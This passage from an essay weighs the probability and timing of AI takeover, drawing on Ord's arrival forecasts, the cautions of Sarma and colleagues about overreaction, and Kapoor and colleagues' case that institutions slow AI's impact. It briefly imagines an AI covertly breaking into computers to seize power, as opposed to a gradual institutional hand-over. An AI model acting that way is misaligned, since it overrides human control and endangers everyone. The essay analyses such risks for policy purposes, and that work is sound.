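The reply also undermines the argument it is supposed to defend, because if AI capable of takeover could arrive before AI that does most jobs, *r* is higher than people tend to assume and a forecast about jobs matters less. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about policy. They want governments to base security measures on what AI systems have been shown to be able to do, and on whether those abilities actually help attackers more than defenders. Policies for workers can respond later, when effects on jobs appear.

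### Acting without knowing the date

Ord argues that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is a reason to act early. His median estimate is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for better evidence won't solve the problem, because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI has begun to arrive.

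Whether this range of dates supports urgency about takeover depends on what is being forecast. Ord introduces the idea with three example thresholds: AI that could take over if it had the wrong aims, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could be reached many years apart. His own forecast uses a stricter standard, which requires AI to be powerful enough to take over *and* to be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives this a 1-in-5 chance of happening in the next five years. That estimate is relevant to whether AI will be able to take over, but it doesn't cover whether the AI would have the wrong aims.

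Ord's reasoning also supports work that pays off slowly. A book might take five years to have any influence, but if transformative AI has a 1-in-5 chance of arriving first, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord thinks the world as a whole is doing too little to prepare for AI arriving early, but that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that would take five years or more.

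However, uncertainty does not determine how much to spend on precautions. Sarma and colleagues set out the familiar argument that preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much, but they also list the harms of excessive caution. Badly designed rules could favour large companies over small ones, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. They warn that people could use the argument to justify almost any precaution against a possible catastrophe. A government might sensibly pay for an expensive safeguard if the chance of disaster were 15% and refuse if it were one in a million, although the outcome would be uncertain in both cases. An expensive measure needs at least a rough defence of *p* and *r*, though cheap and reversible ones need less evidence.

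### How much institutions would slow AI down

A different challenge comes from people who expect AI to become very capable but doubt that its capabilities will quickly turn into power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan remain sceptical of sudden change but expect capabilities to improve quickly. They think the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

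Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but companies will still need clinical trials, which take years. They want reformers to ask how trials could become faster, instead of treating the delay as irrelevant or permanent.

If they are right, *p* is lower for any takeover in which people gradually hand their institutions over to AI, because each hospital, court and army would take time to change. The argument is weaker for a takeover by an AI that acts in secret, because an AI that was breaking into computers would not wait for regulators' approval as a law-abiding drug company does. Physical obstacles would slow both kinds of takeover.

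Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test for it regularly. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced. This result fits the evidence that AI is better at improving known methods than at inventing new ones. It also suggests that high scores on well-defined tasks may make a strategic actor seem nearer than it is. But these results reflect AI's abilities in 2026, and the gap could close.

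The argument from preparation time holds despite this challenge, and Kapoor and colleagues could use it too. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient to harm from AI, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence. Both efforts would take years, so there is a case for starting now even if takeover is unlikely.

Greater resilience would raise the level of capability an AI needs to be a strategic actor, which by definition can overcome organised human opposition. An AI that could defeat today's banks, power grids and armies might fail against better-defended ones, so stronger defences would lower both *p* and *r*, whatever happened to jobs. These defences would have to improve at least as fast as AI does. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few months, nobody would have time to build them after the takeoff began.
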